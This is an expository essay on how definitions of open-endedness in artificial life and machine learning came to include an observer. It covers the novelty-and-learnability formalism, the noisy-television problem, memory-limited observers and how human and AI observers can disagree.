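# Human and AI observers in definitions of open-endedness

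## How open-endedness came to be defined by an observer

A process is open-ended if it never stops producing new things. Biological evolution is the standard example. It has produced new forms of life for about four billion years and, as far as biologists can tell, has not stopped. Human science and technology are usually counted as examples too. A program that searches for a good wing shape and halts when it finds one is not open-ended. Neither is a clock, which keeps running but only repeats the same movements.

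The idea of open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike processes in software, hardware and chemistry. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up, hoping for systems that keep discovering things after they have learned everything in their training data. The older definitions described only the process. Two definitions published in 2023 and 2024 add an observer, which is a person, group or program that judges whether what the process makes is new. Researchers moved towards including an observer because they kept finding in their own simulations that a system can change forever without doing anything interesting.

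### Artificial life and the word "interesting"

Thomas Ray's simulated world, Tierra, is the classic example of a system whose evolution stalled. Its organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, noted that Tierra and a later system, Avida, produced a rich variety of organisms early on and then petered out, probably because the organisms had exhausted a fairly simple environment. In a Tierra run of six billion instructions, he found that the longest organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity showed no sign of rising. Taylor, in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, credits this kind of stall with starting the field of "open-ended evolution".

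Researchers then tried to measure what was missing. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of "activity statistics" for grading how open-ended an evolving system is, and Geb, an artificial world by Alastair Channon, reached the top grade. Nobody was satisfied, because Geb still fell far short of nature. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) reports that anyone watching could see creatures learning to chase each other or to grow faster, and not much else.

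Arend Hintze described an even simpler case in 2019. His agents start in the middle of a grid and follow a genome written in three symbols, for right, left and forward. An agent scores points for each square it crosses, but fewer if many others crossed the same square. Hintze found that both the complexity of the genomes, measured by their compressed size, and the diversity between runs grew exponentially. On that basis, he claimed to have met every requirement for open-ended evolution set out in several earlier publications. Taylor, whose requirements were among them, disputes this, but both men agree that the agents' behaviour, walking along ever more varied paths, is underwhelming. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues call the resulting diversity trivial because the new agents differ from one another but are statistically much the same.

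Hintze's own reaction was to ask for better definitions of complexity and diversity. But existing verbal definitions of open-endedness already relied on words that somebody has to interpret. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) collect several in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. Bedau's, from 1998, refers to "significantly new kinds" of adaptive response, Taylor's, from 1999, to components that never stop evolving new forms, and a third, from 2008, to a possible indefinite increase in complexity. Soros and colleagues find no agreed way to measure any of these. Packard and colleagues put "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions" at the head of their own classification, and admitted in the same article that "interesting" made the category vague and subjective.

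The other reaction is to accept that somebody is judging and to write the judge into the definition. Stanley and colleagues give the homely example of a bicycle with gears, which looks like an innovation only in a world with hills and to people who care about getting up them. Standish had already done something similar in mathematics. A common measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, gives random strings the highest scores of all, because nothing much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. Yet a person shown page after page of random letters sees the same thing every time, namely gibberish. So Standish put the interpreter into the formula. He took the complexity of a string x to be the limit, as s grows, of

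C(x) = s log₂ N − log₂ ω(s, x)

where N is the number of letters in the alphabet and ω(s, x) is the number of strings of length up to s that the interpreter treats as equivalent to x. A human reader lumps almost all strings together as gibberish. For a random x, then, ω is close to N^s, the two terms cancel, and the complexity is zero. With a different interpreter the same string may score differently.

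Standish also thought people would be too slow to watch such systems, and he called for a "coevolving system observer", a program that would learn to recognise complexity as the system produced it. Packard and colleagues report a modest version from Bedau and others. A learning algorithm followed the stream of human patents, and the researchers counted a new industrial cluster as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. Researchers had therefore proposed or used observers, including automatic ones, some time before anyone based a general definition on them.

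### Something new, again and again

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, supplied the first of the two recent definitions. They work on agents that learn to reach goals, often goals the agents set for themselves, and they complained that earlier attempts to define open-ended learning had bundled it with autonomy, intrinsic motivation, abstraction and more. They wanted one elementary property. In their wording a "process" generates "tokens"; the more usual words now are *system* for whatever produces the sequence and *artifact* for one of its products. With those words substituted, the definition runs:

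An observer considers a system open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the system generates an artifact that is new to that observer.

The observer can be a person whose judgement nobody can inspect, or an algorithm with an explicit measure of novelty. Two observers may disagree about whether an artifact differs enough from its predecessors to count as novel.

A short proof shows that this definition requires the number of distinct artifacts to grow without limit. Let |Tok_t| be the number of artifacts up to time t that the observer considers distinct. The definition guarantees a new artifact at some later time t′, so |Tok_t′| ≥ |Tok_t| + 1. Applying the definition again from t′ adds at least one more, and after N applications the count has risen by at least N. Since N can be any number, the count has no upper bound. A system with a finite stock of artifacts therefore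 can't meet the definition, however large the stock and in whatever order the artifacts appear. For example, an agent that cycles forever among a million strategies isn't open-ended, even though it never stops changing.

The proof also shows how little the definition requires. The wait between new artifacts can grow without limit, and the novelty can be trivial. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of the goals "count to N" for larger and larger N. Every goal is new and the sequence never ends, so the condition holds. Their other example is a machine told to travel at ever higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. These goals cover only a limited range and get closer and closer together.

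Sigaud and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude trivial novelty. One is to have "demanding observers" who require artifacts to be substantially or interestingly new. The other is to require a stream of new *kinds* of goal, with new goals inside each kind, although they concede that the kinds could also be trivial. Both remedies bring back "interesting", the word the field had been trying to get rid of. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nothing in the definition implies that an agent gets better at anything.

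### Novel and learnable

A year later, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the observer in the definition but had it make predictions. An artifact is new to the extent that the observer fails to predict it. They also required that the observer be able to learn from what has come before. They credit the intuition to the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros, who said that an open-ended system surprises us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

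A system counts as open-ended for a given observer if and only if its artifacts, taken in order, are novel to that observer and the observer can learn from them.

A system S produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer O watches them and keeps a statistical model, which it can use at any time to predict a future artifact. X̂_t is the prediction the observer makes after seeing the first t artifacts. When a later artifact X_T arrives, a *loss* ℓ(X̂_t, X_T), or ℓ(t,T) for short, measures how bad the prediction was. The loss therefore depends on both how many artifacts the observer has seen (t) and which artifact it is trying to predict (T).

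The system is **novel** if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].

If the observer stops learning at any moment t, then for every later artifact T there is an artifact after T that the observer would predict even worse. Artifacts that are easier to predict may come between the two.

The system is **learnable** if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

Now hold the artifact fixed and let the observer see more of what preceded it. The longer history must always give the better prediction.

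E stands for the expected value of the loss, which is its average over any randomness in the artifacts. If we could run many identical copies of the system and show them to the observer, the average loss across the copies would approximate this value.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with an example in which the system is a research laboratory, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would have trouble predicting Maxwell's equations, more trouble predicting quantum mechanics, and would be lost in current particle physics, so the papers are novel to that student. They are also learnable, because a student who reads them in order finds that each one helps with later ones, and citations exist partly for this reason.

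Novelty is judged by a frozen observer. For any given paper, the student *as she is today* would find some later paper more shocking. People tend to misread this as meaning that, as she keeps reading, she finds each paper more shocking than the last. Hughes and colleagues compare the frozen observer's surprise with the economist G. L. S. Shackle's notion of "potential surprise", which is how surprised a person would be by an outcome if, when it came, they still saw the world as they do now.

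The table below shows the difference. Each row represents an observer who stopped learning after artifact t, and each column represents an artifact T to predict. Suppose the expected loss is the distance between the two times, ℓ(t,T) = T − t.

| Seen so far | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t = 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
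| t = 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |

The losses rise along each row, which satisfies the novelty condition. T′ = T + 1 always serves as the harder artifact, because (T + 1) − t is greater than T − t. The losses fall down each column, because t′ > t makes T − t′ smaller than T − t, and this satisfies the learnability condition. Both conditions hold for every t and T, so a system with these losses is open-ended to this observer. The first entry in each row, the loss on the next artifact, is always 1, so an observer who keeps up is never more surprised than before.

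A system that counts upward would give such a table if the observer always predicted that the last number it saw would come up again. Artifact T is the number T, so if the loss is the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, the observer's error is exactly T − t. Counting, the trivial case from Sigaud and colleagues, is therefore open-ended even by the stricter definition if the observer is this simple. An observer that extends a straight line through the last two numbers predicts the rest perfectly from t = 2 onward. Its rows are all zeros, so no later artifact is harder to predict than any other, and the sequence is not novel to it. A dull sequence can meet the prediction-based definition for some observers, but it fails for any observer that can work out its pattern, just as a Go program holds no novelty for an oracle that already knows perfect play.

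The steps may also be tiny. If the table instead uses ℓ(t,T) = 1 − 1/(T − t), the losses along the top row are 0, ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, always rising but never reaching 1, and the losses down each column fall. Both conditions still hold, so the formulas don't exclude the machine that creeps toward its top speed.

Even so, other papers have adopted the definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses it as the basis for discussing risk, partly because specifying an observer makes clear who is at risk. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that a system can be novel and learnable without ever improving.

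### Two televisions

A television that receives only static best illustrates the advantage of requiring both properties. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose reward for exploring was their own prediction error, so the agents sought out whatever they could not predict. This worked surprisingly well in video games, but it has an obvious weakness, because pure randomness never becomes predictable. To test this, they put a television in a nine-room maze with a goal in the far room, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal reliably when the run was long enough.

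Static is not open-ended under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, although an observer who counted every different frame as new would call it open-ended for longer than anyone could watch. Suppose each pixel is black or white with equal chance, and predictions are scored with logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ p bits for an outcome the observer gave probability p. An observer who has seen only a few frames might put the chance of black at 60 per cent. Its average loss is then −½ log₂ 0.6 − ½ log₂ 0.4, or about 1.03 bits per pixel. After more frames it settles on 50 per cent, and its loss falls to exactly 1 bit. So the loss falls down each column of the table, as learnability requires, at least until the observer has the odds exactly right. Novelty requires the loss to rise along each row, but it stays constant because every future frame has the same odds. An observer frozen at 60 per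 cent has an average loss of 1.03 bits per pixel on the next frame and on the millionth. Hughes and colleagues describe the novelty as running out once the observer's model has converged, but by their formula static is never novel, which strengthens their conclusion.

This argument depends on using the expected value. Individual frames of static vary, and occasionally one will fit the observer's guess worse than any before it. Averaging removes these flukes and leaves only aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of watching can reduce and which is the same for every frame. In practice someone has to estimate the average, and Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric part from the loss. This is easier for a simulation, which can be run a thousand times, than for a research laboratory or the biosphere, where there is only one run to observe.

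If someone with a remote control switches the television at regular intervals to a channel with a new, arbitrary pattern of randomness, each switch can bring a surprise, and the surprises may continue indefinitely. But the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so a longer history doesn't lower the loss, and learnability fails. Whether the switched television is novel in the strict sense depends on what one averages over. If the average includes the choice of channel, and every choice is drawn from the same distribution, then all distant channels have the same expected loss in advance and novelty fails too. Static differs from the switched television in that the observer can learn it, after which it offers nothing new.

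Experimenters still run into the same problem. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes populations of language-model agents that leave artifacts for one another to extend. In the experimental conditions called Abundance and Artifact Cost, the agents produced novel artifacts at higher rates, but the artifacts scored only 0.63 and 0.60 for complexity, compared with 0.73 in the best condition, where a modest share of artifacts were highly novel. The researchers attribute the extra novelty to noisier generation and cite the noisy television problem.

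### The loss stands in for interest

Hughes and colleagues say that the choice of loss represents what is interesting, though the word "interesting" does not appear in these formulas. The loss counts only errors on the features of an artifact that the observer has decided are worth learning about. The student in their example may ignore a paper's font but pay close attention to a method that gives record results, so a loss for that student would not penalize failing to predict the font. A historian of typography would want a different loss, and might find the same papers repetitive or might still find them interesting after the laboratory had stopped producing new physics.

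Elsewhere in the same article they equate interest with learnability itself. The two statements are reasonably consistent, since the loss determines which features count and learnability requires that the observer make progress on them. Static does not interest us in this sense because after a while we can make no more progress on it.

This definition improves on "interesting new kinds of entities" because it can be stated precisely. Once the observer and the loss are specified, theorems and experiments can address whether a system is open-ended. The definition is still subjective, but all of the subjectivity is now in the choice of the loss ℓ, and the definition gives almost no guidance on how to choose it.

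The definition does impose one rule on the loss. It must treat artifacts and predictions equally, and the observer must fix it in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produced, invent a novel and learnable sequence, and credit the system with it. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student who judges a stack of papers without reading them and does their own research instead. As the table above shows, a "loss" that returned T − t regardless of the artifacts would pass every system, even one whose output never changed.

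The rule prevents that kind of fraud, but two honest people can still fix different losses in advance and reach opposite verdicts. A careless person can also choose a loss that rewards font changes.

### Relaxing the conditions, and a version in bits

Learnability as written is harsh. *Every* longer history must give a strictly better prediction of *every* later artifact. One misleading paper, after which the student predicts a single later result slightly worse, is enough to disqualify the laboratory. Hughes and colleagues regard this as too strict for practical use and offer a softer condition:

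∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ.

The probability that seeing more fails to help the observer should be below some small δ. This condition compares actual losses, whereas the original compared averages. It leaves open whether δ should be constant or vary with the three times involved. The choice could matter, because an observer might reasonably gain very little from one extra paper and a great deal from fifty.

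They suggest a matching change to novelty, under which the loss should be unlikely to fall as T increases. This version is stricter than the original in one respect, although they present it as a weakening. A frozen observer's losses on successive artifacts might run 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7 and so on. This sequence meets the original condition because an artifact with a higher loss always comes later, but it fails the probabilistic version because the loss drops at every second step. A science that alternates breakthroughs with routine work looks rather like this sequence.

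They also restate the definition in terms of compression, on the principle that whoever can predict a thing well can describe it briefly. Under logarithmic loss the link is direct, since an outcome with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record. The observer now holds a compression scheme C that depends on the history h_t of the first t artifacts, and |C_{h_t}(X_T)| is the number of bits it needs for artifact T. Novelty becomes

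∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : |C_{h_t}(X_T′)| > |C_{h_t}(X_T)|

and learnability becomes

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : |C_{h_t′}(X_T)| < |C_{h_t}(X_T)|.

With today's encoding scheme, some later artifact always takes more bits than any given one, but a scheme built on a longer history encodes that later artifact in fewer bits. Hughes and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this definition is equivalent to the first version under suitable conditions.

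In this version, increasing size alone can produce novelty. Suppose a television screen gains one random pixel with every frame. Frame T takes about T bits to record, so novelty holds. Knowing the earlier frames doesn't reduce that number, so learnability fails, and only this second condition keeps the television from counting as open-ended.

The compression version accounts for interest through what the observer may discard. The compression can be lossy, meaning that the observer stores an artifact in fewer bits and accepts an imperfect reconstruction, provided the error, again measured by a loss, stays under a threshold ε. A student taking notes on a paper, for example, records the method but not the font. Standish's reader, who classes all random strings as gibberish, is an extreme case. Because any particular ε is arbitrary, Hughes and colleagues also sketch a version that considers all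 thresholds together. In this version, each pair t and T has a curve of the bits needed against the error allowed, and the curves are arranged in a grid like the table above. The curves should get fatter along each row and flatter down each column. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that "fatter" and "flatter" can be made exact in several ways and leave the choice to later work.

### How long it lasts

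Sigaud and colleagues accept that nobody can check their definition in practice, because verifying "for any t" and "there is always a later T′" would mean waiting forever. They suggest instead counting how many new goals an agent discovers over time and extrapolating the curve. They would call the agent open-ended if the count keeps growing, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it flattens toward a constant.

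Hughes and colleagues include the limit in their definition. An observer has a *time horizon* τ, and a system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if the conditions hold for t and T below τ. If they hold however large τ becomes, the system is infinitely open-ended. Their worked example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The artifacts are successive versions of the agent, and the observer is a person trying to predict what each version can do. The agent keeps gaining new abilities at first, but the novelty levels off after about a month of training because the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network are limited. AdA is therefore open-ended to that observer with a horizon of about a month.

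The horizon τ limits t and T but cannot limit T′. With t fixed, an observer who stops at τ has only finitely many losses to compare, so one of them must be the largest. If the harder artifact T′ also had to arrive before τ, no system would pass. In the top row of the table, for example, the largest loss is 5, at T = 6, and the artifact that exceeds it is number 7, which is outside the table. A claim that a system is novel up to its horizon therefore rests partly on an artifact beyond the horizon, which the observer can only extrapolate to, much as Sigaud and colleagues extrapolate their curves. Learnability avoids this problem because all three of its times fall inside the horizon. A single clear case in which more history made the average prediction worse is enough to refute it.

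A system can also stop being open-ended because of the observer's limits. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order, from simpler articles to harder ones. Every so often an article is less predictable than any before it, and because the topics are related, earlier articles help the reader learn from later ones. Then the reader's memory fills up. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is gets no help from the earlier article on derivatives when reading about the chain rule, so learnability fails. A reader with a better memory could keep learning from the same articles in the same order.

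## How two observers can disagree about the same system

Both conditions in the definition of open-endedness depend on the observer. A system is not open-ended to an observer that already knows so much that nothing the system produces is novel, or that learns so little that earlier artifacts don't help with later ones. For example, Wikipedia stops being open-ended to a reader whose memory fills up, even though the articles haven't changed. A person and a trained model differ in what they know and how they learn, so they can disagree about the same system, and either may be the one that finds it not open-ended.

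### Knowing too much and learning too little

Hughes and colleagues consider how a system that designs aircraft would look to a mouse, a student of aerospace engineering and a superintelligent alien. The mouse may find every aircraft novel, but it can't grasp the principles behind them, so seeing more aircraft doesn't help it predict the next one. The alien knows enough about aerospace to understand every design, so none surprises it. The student can't predict the next design but gets better at predicting with practice, so the system is open-ended only to the student.

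The formulas are slightly stricter than this description. They require losses to increase along each row of a table like the earlier one and decrease down each column. If the alien predicts every design perfectly, all its losses are zero and can't decrease. The system then fails the learnability condition as well as the novelty condition, even though the alien understands the designs completely. The system may also fail both conditions for the mouse. If every aircraft baffles the mouse equally, its losses are high but level, like those of someone watching static. A rejection alone therefore doesn't show whether the observer was too ignorant or too well informed, but the size of its losses does.

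In another example, the artifacts are successive versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Suppose an oracle knows the Nash strategy for Go, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, and tries to predict how often each version will beat it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the oracle will never find any version novel.

That conclusion depends on what the oracle tries to predict. An oracle that plays Go perfectly knows the best move in every position, but not which mistake a half-trained program will make. It might therefore still be surprised by AlphaZero's moves if it tried to predict them.

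The oracle is too strong to be surprised by the late versions of AlphaZero, but those versions are too strong for an average human player to learn from. AlphaZero becomes novel to this player earlier in training than it does to an expert. At some point it also stops being learnable, because the player can't work out how to improve by studying such an unusual style. Experts have learned more from these programs. Hughes and colleagues write that systems remain open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers.

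Even a single reader can run into both problems. Someone who reads Wikipedia across all subjects will run out of memory before finishing the articles. Someone who reads only the articles on elliptic-curve cryptography, a branch of code-making, will eventually understand them all and find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues suggest that technology has stayed open-ended to humanity because people compress what they know into a form their collective memory can hold.

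### Four possible verdicts

With one person and one model watching the same system, there are four possible outcomes, and each has an example.

| | Open-ended to the model | Not open-ended to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended to the person** | A laboratory's papers, read in order by a student and by a model that starts with no more physics than the student and keeps training on what it reads | Wikipedia articles, ordered from simple to hard, for a newcomer and for a model that has already learned them all |
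| **Not open-ended to the person** | Late versions of AlphaZero, for an average player and for a stronger Go program that can still learn from them | Television static |

These verdicts hold only up to some time horizon. The newcomer's memory will eventually fill up, and the stronger Go program may eventually have nothing left to learn.

The top right cell resembles an argument by Hughes and colleagues about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad human data. They treat the model as the system and its output as the artifacts, and argue that the model isn't open-ended to any observer who can model its training data. The data are fixed, so such an observer eventually learns their distribution and stops being surprised. A person may still find the output open-ended for a while if the subject is broad enough, because nobody can remember all of it. Hughes and colleagues admit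 that the argument weakens when developers keep retraining the model on new data or users keep giving it new context.

All four cells have examples, so neither verdict implies the other. This is true even when one observer can do everything the other can. The more capable observer can extend a straight line, so it rejects the system that counts upward, which the less capable one accepts. The reverse can happen if a laboratory encrypts its papers and pads them all to the same length. A student without the key sees only static, while a student with the key sees a sequence of papers that may well be open-ended. Knowing whether a model is more or less capable than a person is therefore not enough to infer one's verdict from the other's.

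### A memory that fills up

A small change to the earlier table of losses shows how memory sets the time horizon. In that table the loss was ℓ(t,T) = T − t, so every artifact the observer saw reduced its loss on a later one by 1. Suppose now that only the first C artifacts help, because after that the observer's memory is full. The loss becomes

ℓ(t,T) = T − min(t, C)

where min(t, C) is the smaller of t and C. An observer of the counting system would have exactly these losses if it predicted the last number it saw but couldn't count past C. With C = 3 the table is:

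| Seen so far | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| t = 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t = 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| t = 4 | – | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| t = 5 | – | – | – | – | 3 |

The losses still rise along every row, so the system remains novel. Learnability fails in the column for T = 5, where the losses are 4, 3, 2 and 2, because seeing the fourth artifact did not help the observer predict the fifth.

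The same thing happens for any C. Once the observer has seen C artifacts, one more makes no difference, and its loss on artifact T is T − C both at t = C and at t′ = C + 1. Learnability compares these two losses only for artifacts that come after t′, and the earliest of those is T = C + 2. For any earlier T, both t and t′ are at most C, where each extra artifact still lowers the loss by 1. The conditions therefore hold for all t and T below C + 2 and fail as soon as T = C + 2 is included, which gives a time horizon of

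τ = C + 2.

An observer with C = 3 has a horizon of 5, and an observer with C = 10 has a horizon of 12. They watch the same numbers in the same order and agree for the first four. From the fifth to the eleventh, the system is open-ended only to the observer with the larger memory. They agree again at the twelfth because both have stopped learning.

The observer with the smaller memory is also more surprised. In the original table, the loss on the next artifact was always 1. Here it stays at 1 until the observer's memory is full, then grows by 1 with each new artifact. After twenty artifacts, it is 18 for the observer with C = 3 and 11 for the observer with C = 10. Growing surprise can therefore mean that the observer has fallen behind, and it does not show whether the system has become more inventive.

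The softer version of learnability doesn't help, because extra history is always useless to an observer whose memory is full, not just occasionally. Actual forgetting can be worse, because a reader who forgets an old article to make room for a new one may predict later articles less well. Hughes and colleagues expect a superhuman AI to have a larger memory than people do, and to keep judging itself open-ended after people have stopped judging it that way.

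### A limit for every finite observer

A more general limit, derived here rather than taken from the literature, applies to any observer with a fixed number of internal states.

Suppose the observer has N possible states, that it follows fixed rules, and that the system is deterministic, so there is only one sequence of artifacts it could produce. The observer's prediction of artifact T can depend only on T and on the state the observer is in. For a given T, then, its losses ℓ(1,T), ℓ(2,T), …, ℓ(T−1,T) can take at most N different values. Strict learnability requires each of these losses to be lower than the one before, so all T − 1 of them must differ. This is possible only if T − 1 ≤ N, or

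T ≤ N + 1.

At T = N + 2 there are N + 1 losses but only N possible values, so at least two losses must be equal and learnability fails. The observer that can't count past C needs only C states, one for each number it can hold. Learnability holds for it up to T = C + 1, which is the most any observer with C states can achieve on a deterministic system.

The observer in the original table also remembered only one number, but its horizon was infinite. The limit did not apply to it because the number it remembered kept growing, so it needed an unlimited number of states.

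In practice the limit is very high. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states, and 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. People and models will run into other difficulties long before they reach it. Still, no observer of fixed size can find a deterministic system infinitely open-ended in the strict sense. This limit does not apply to a civilisation that can keep adding libraries, because its size is not fixed.

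Random systems escape the limit, because the definition uses expected losses. The observer may be in a different state in each copy of the system, so the average over the copies can take any number of values even if N is small. Suppose each artifact independently has an even chance of containing a certain clue, and the observer has only two states, before and after finding it. Let its loss on artifact T be 2T without the clue and T with it. After t artifacts the chance that it has not yet found the clue is 2⁻ᵗ, and its expected loss is

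E[ℓ(t,T)] = T(1 + 2⁻ᵗ).

This rises with T and falls with t forever, so the system is infinitely open-ended to an observer with two states. But in any single run, the observer learns only one thing, and only once. After twenty artifacts, fewer than one in a million copies of the observer have anything left to learn. The result is mathematically valid, but nobody would call this endless learning.

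### What separates a trained model from a person

A trained model and a person differ in the data they start from as well as in memory. A language model that has read physics textbooks can predict Maxwell's equations from the outset, so a sequence of papers that would surprise a student who knows only Newton is not novel to the model. But the student may have seen years of failed laboratory experiments that nobody wrote up.

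Human and AI observers also differ in their loss. People can rarely say exactly which features of an artifact they are trying to predict. A language model is trained with an explicit loss, which usually scores its prediction of each successive piece of text. A change in a journal's house style affects that loss, but a new method affects it only to the extent that it changes the words. Anyone who wants the model to judge the method has to supply a different loss.

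A more serious difference is that people keep learning from what they read, while most models stop changing when their training ends. Suppose a finished model judges artifacts one at a time, without the earlier ones in its input. Its prediction of artifact T, and therefore its loss, is then the same for every t, so no system is learnable to it. It can still judge whether an artifact is interesting, but it does not meet the definition of an observer. It would meet the definition only if someone kept training it on the artifacts or put the earlier ones into its input. Inputs have a maximum length, which works much like the memory cap C.

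Reading speed affects which limit an observer reaches first. The time horizon is measured in artifacts, but a person reads them in calendar time. A model might read a laboratory's entire output in an afternoon and exhaust its novelty, while a person might retire before reaching that point.

Finally, an experimenter can copy a model, which makes AI observers far more convenient for measurement. Testing either condition directly requires freezing the observer at chosen moments. With a model, the experimenter can save a copy after each artifact and go back to any of them. A student can't return to the state they were in before reading a paper, so the experimenter would need several students and would have to assume they were alike. Copies of one model can't replace a varied group of observers, though, because they all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

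### The charge of subjectivity

Two observers can reach different verdicts on the same system, and Hughes and colleagues accept that critics could therefore call their definition of open-endedness subjective. Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros gave a workshop talk in 2016 on the role of subjectivity in evaluating open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues reply that their definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed. If the observer is a group of people, for example, an experimenter can measure how well those people predict the system. Similarly, whether a book is readable depends on the reader, but whether a particular ten-year-old can read it is a matter of fact.

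This is a good answer to the charge that the definition is mere taste, but a weaker answer to Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023), whom Hughes and colleagues cite alongside Stanley and Soros. In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, Stepney and Hickinbotham object to any attempt to quantify open-endedness. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside the current model of its behaviour, and therefore outside any measure based on that model.

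Stepney and Hickinbotham support this with eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which small programs react with one another. The runs tested whether spreading the programs out in space would protect them against parasites. It did, and the programs also evolved a range of new behaviours in their arms race with the parasites. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that the analysis began with general measures, chiefly one of evolutionary activity. Stepney and Hickinbotham then added measures specific to the innovations they had seen, and they expect every study of open-endedness to need both steps.

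Fixing the observer doesn't answer this objection, because it also fixes the loss. The observer's predictions can improve as it learns, but the features that count stay the same. If the system innovates in a feature the loss doesn't measure, the observer will miss it. Yet letting the observer change the loss freely would allow the fraud that fixing it in advance prevents. A reasonable compromise would be to design a new loss after studying some runs and then test it on fresh ones. This would work for Stringmol but would be much harder for human science, which has only one run.

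### Whether reasonable observers would converge

Hughes and colleagues offer a second, more tentative reply. They call it an open question whether all "reasonable" observers would judge the same systems to be open-ended. One might believe, they say, that Solomonoff induction is the objectively correct way to predict. If reasonable observers are those whose predictions eventually approximate it, they should eventually agree on which systems are open-ended.

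Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting any sequence. The predictor considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output matches the data so far. It then predicts what comes next by a weighted vote, in which a program of length n bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The lengths of programs depend on the programming language, but the length of the shortest program for a string differs between two universal languages by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, a standard result given in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

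Ideal observers that predict by a weighted vote of programs would eventually agree about any system that is itself a deterministic program. As data accumulate, the total weight of the programs still in the vote falls toward, but never below, the weight of those that reproduce the entire sequence. The share of the vote held by programs that will go wrong later therefore shrinks to zero, and the observer's loss on every later artifact, however distant, drops below any given threshold. Any remaining novelty is vanishingly small, though the formulas don't exclude it. AlphaZero's training run with a fixed random seed is a deterministic program, so an ideal observer would eventually find it as unsurprising as the Go oracle does. The observers would then agree, but one of the best examples of an open-ended system would be lost.

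No real observer can run Solomonoff induction, because no general method can determine which programs will produce the data and which will run forever without doing so. Real observers can at most approximate it with limited computation, and observers with different limits may disagree for as long as they exist.

The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret seed of k bits into a much longer string. Cryptographers count a generator as secure if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of k) can tell its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi and colleagues note that this is equivalent to requiring that no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture, but have not proved, that secure generators exist. Solomonoff induction would learn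 to predict the output of one because it considers every seed, whereas a real observer facing a 256-bit seed would have up to 2²⁵⁶ seeds to try.

The Solomonoff argument doesn't make observers agree within their own horizons, and the verdicts they reach there are the ones that matter. Because 2²⁵⁶ is finite, an observer whose computing budget keeps growing will eventually find the seed, but no person or model will last that long. A laboratory that encrypts its papers with the generator will therefore remain open-ended to those who hold the seed and static to everyone else.

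Observers who are part of the system they study may have further reasons to disagree. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs, and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions, cannot "agree to disagree". In the economic model in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), people inside an open-ended system can agree to disagree, because each can theorise only from a local frame of reference. The model doesn't apply directly to an observer outside the system, but people are part of science and the economy.

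Some evidence supports a more modest kind of convergence. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared three selections of theorems from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics: those that contributors marked as main results, those on curated lists, and those that the library's documentation calls by a name. Any two selections shared only 3 to 10 per cent of their combined theorems. Gangloff then fitted weights for features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof, and the range of subfields the proof draws on, to see what each group favoured.

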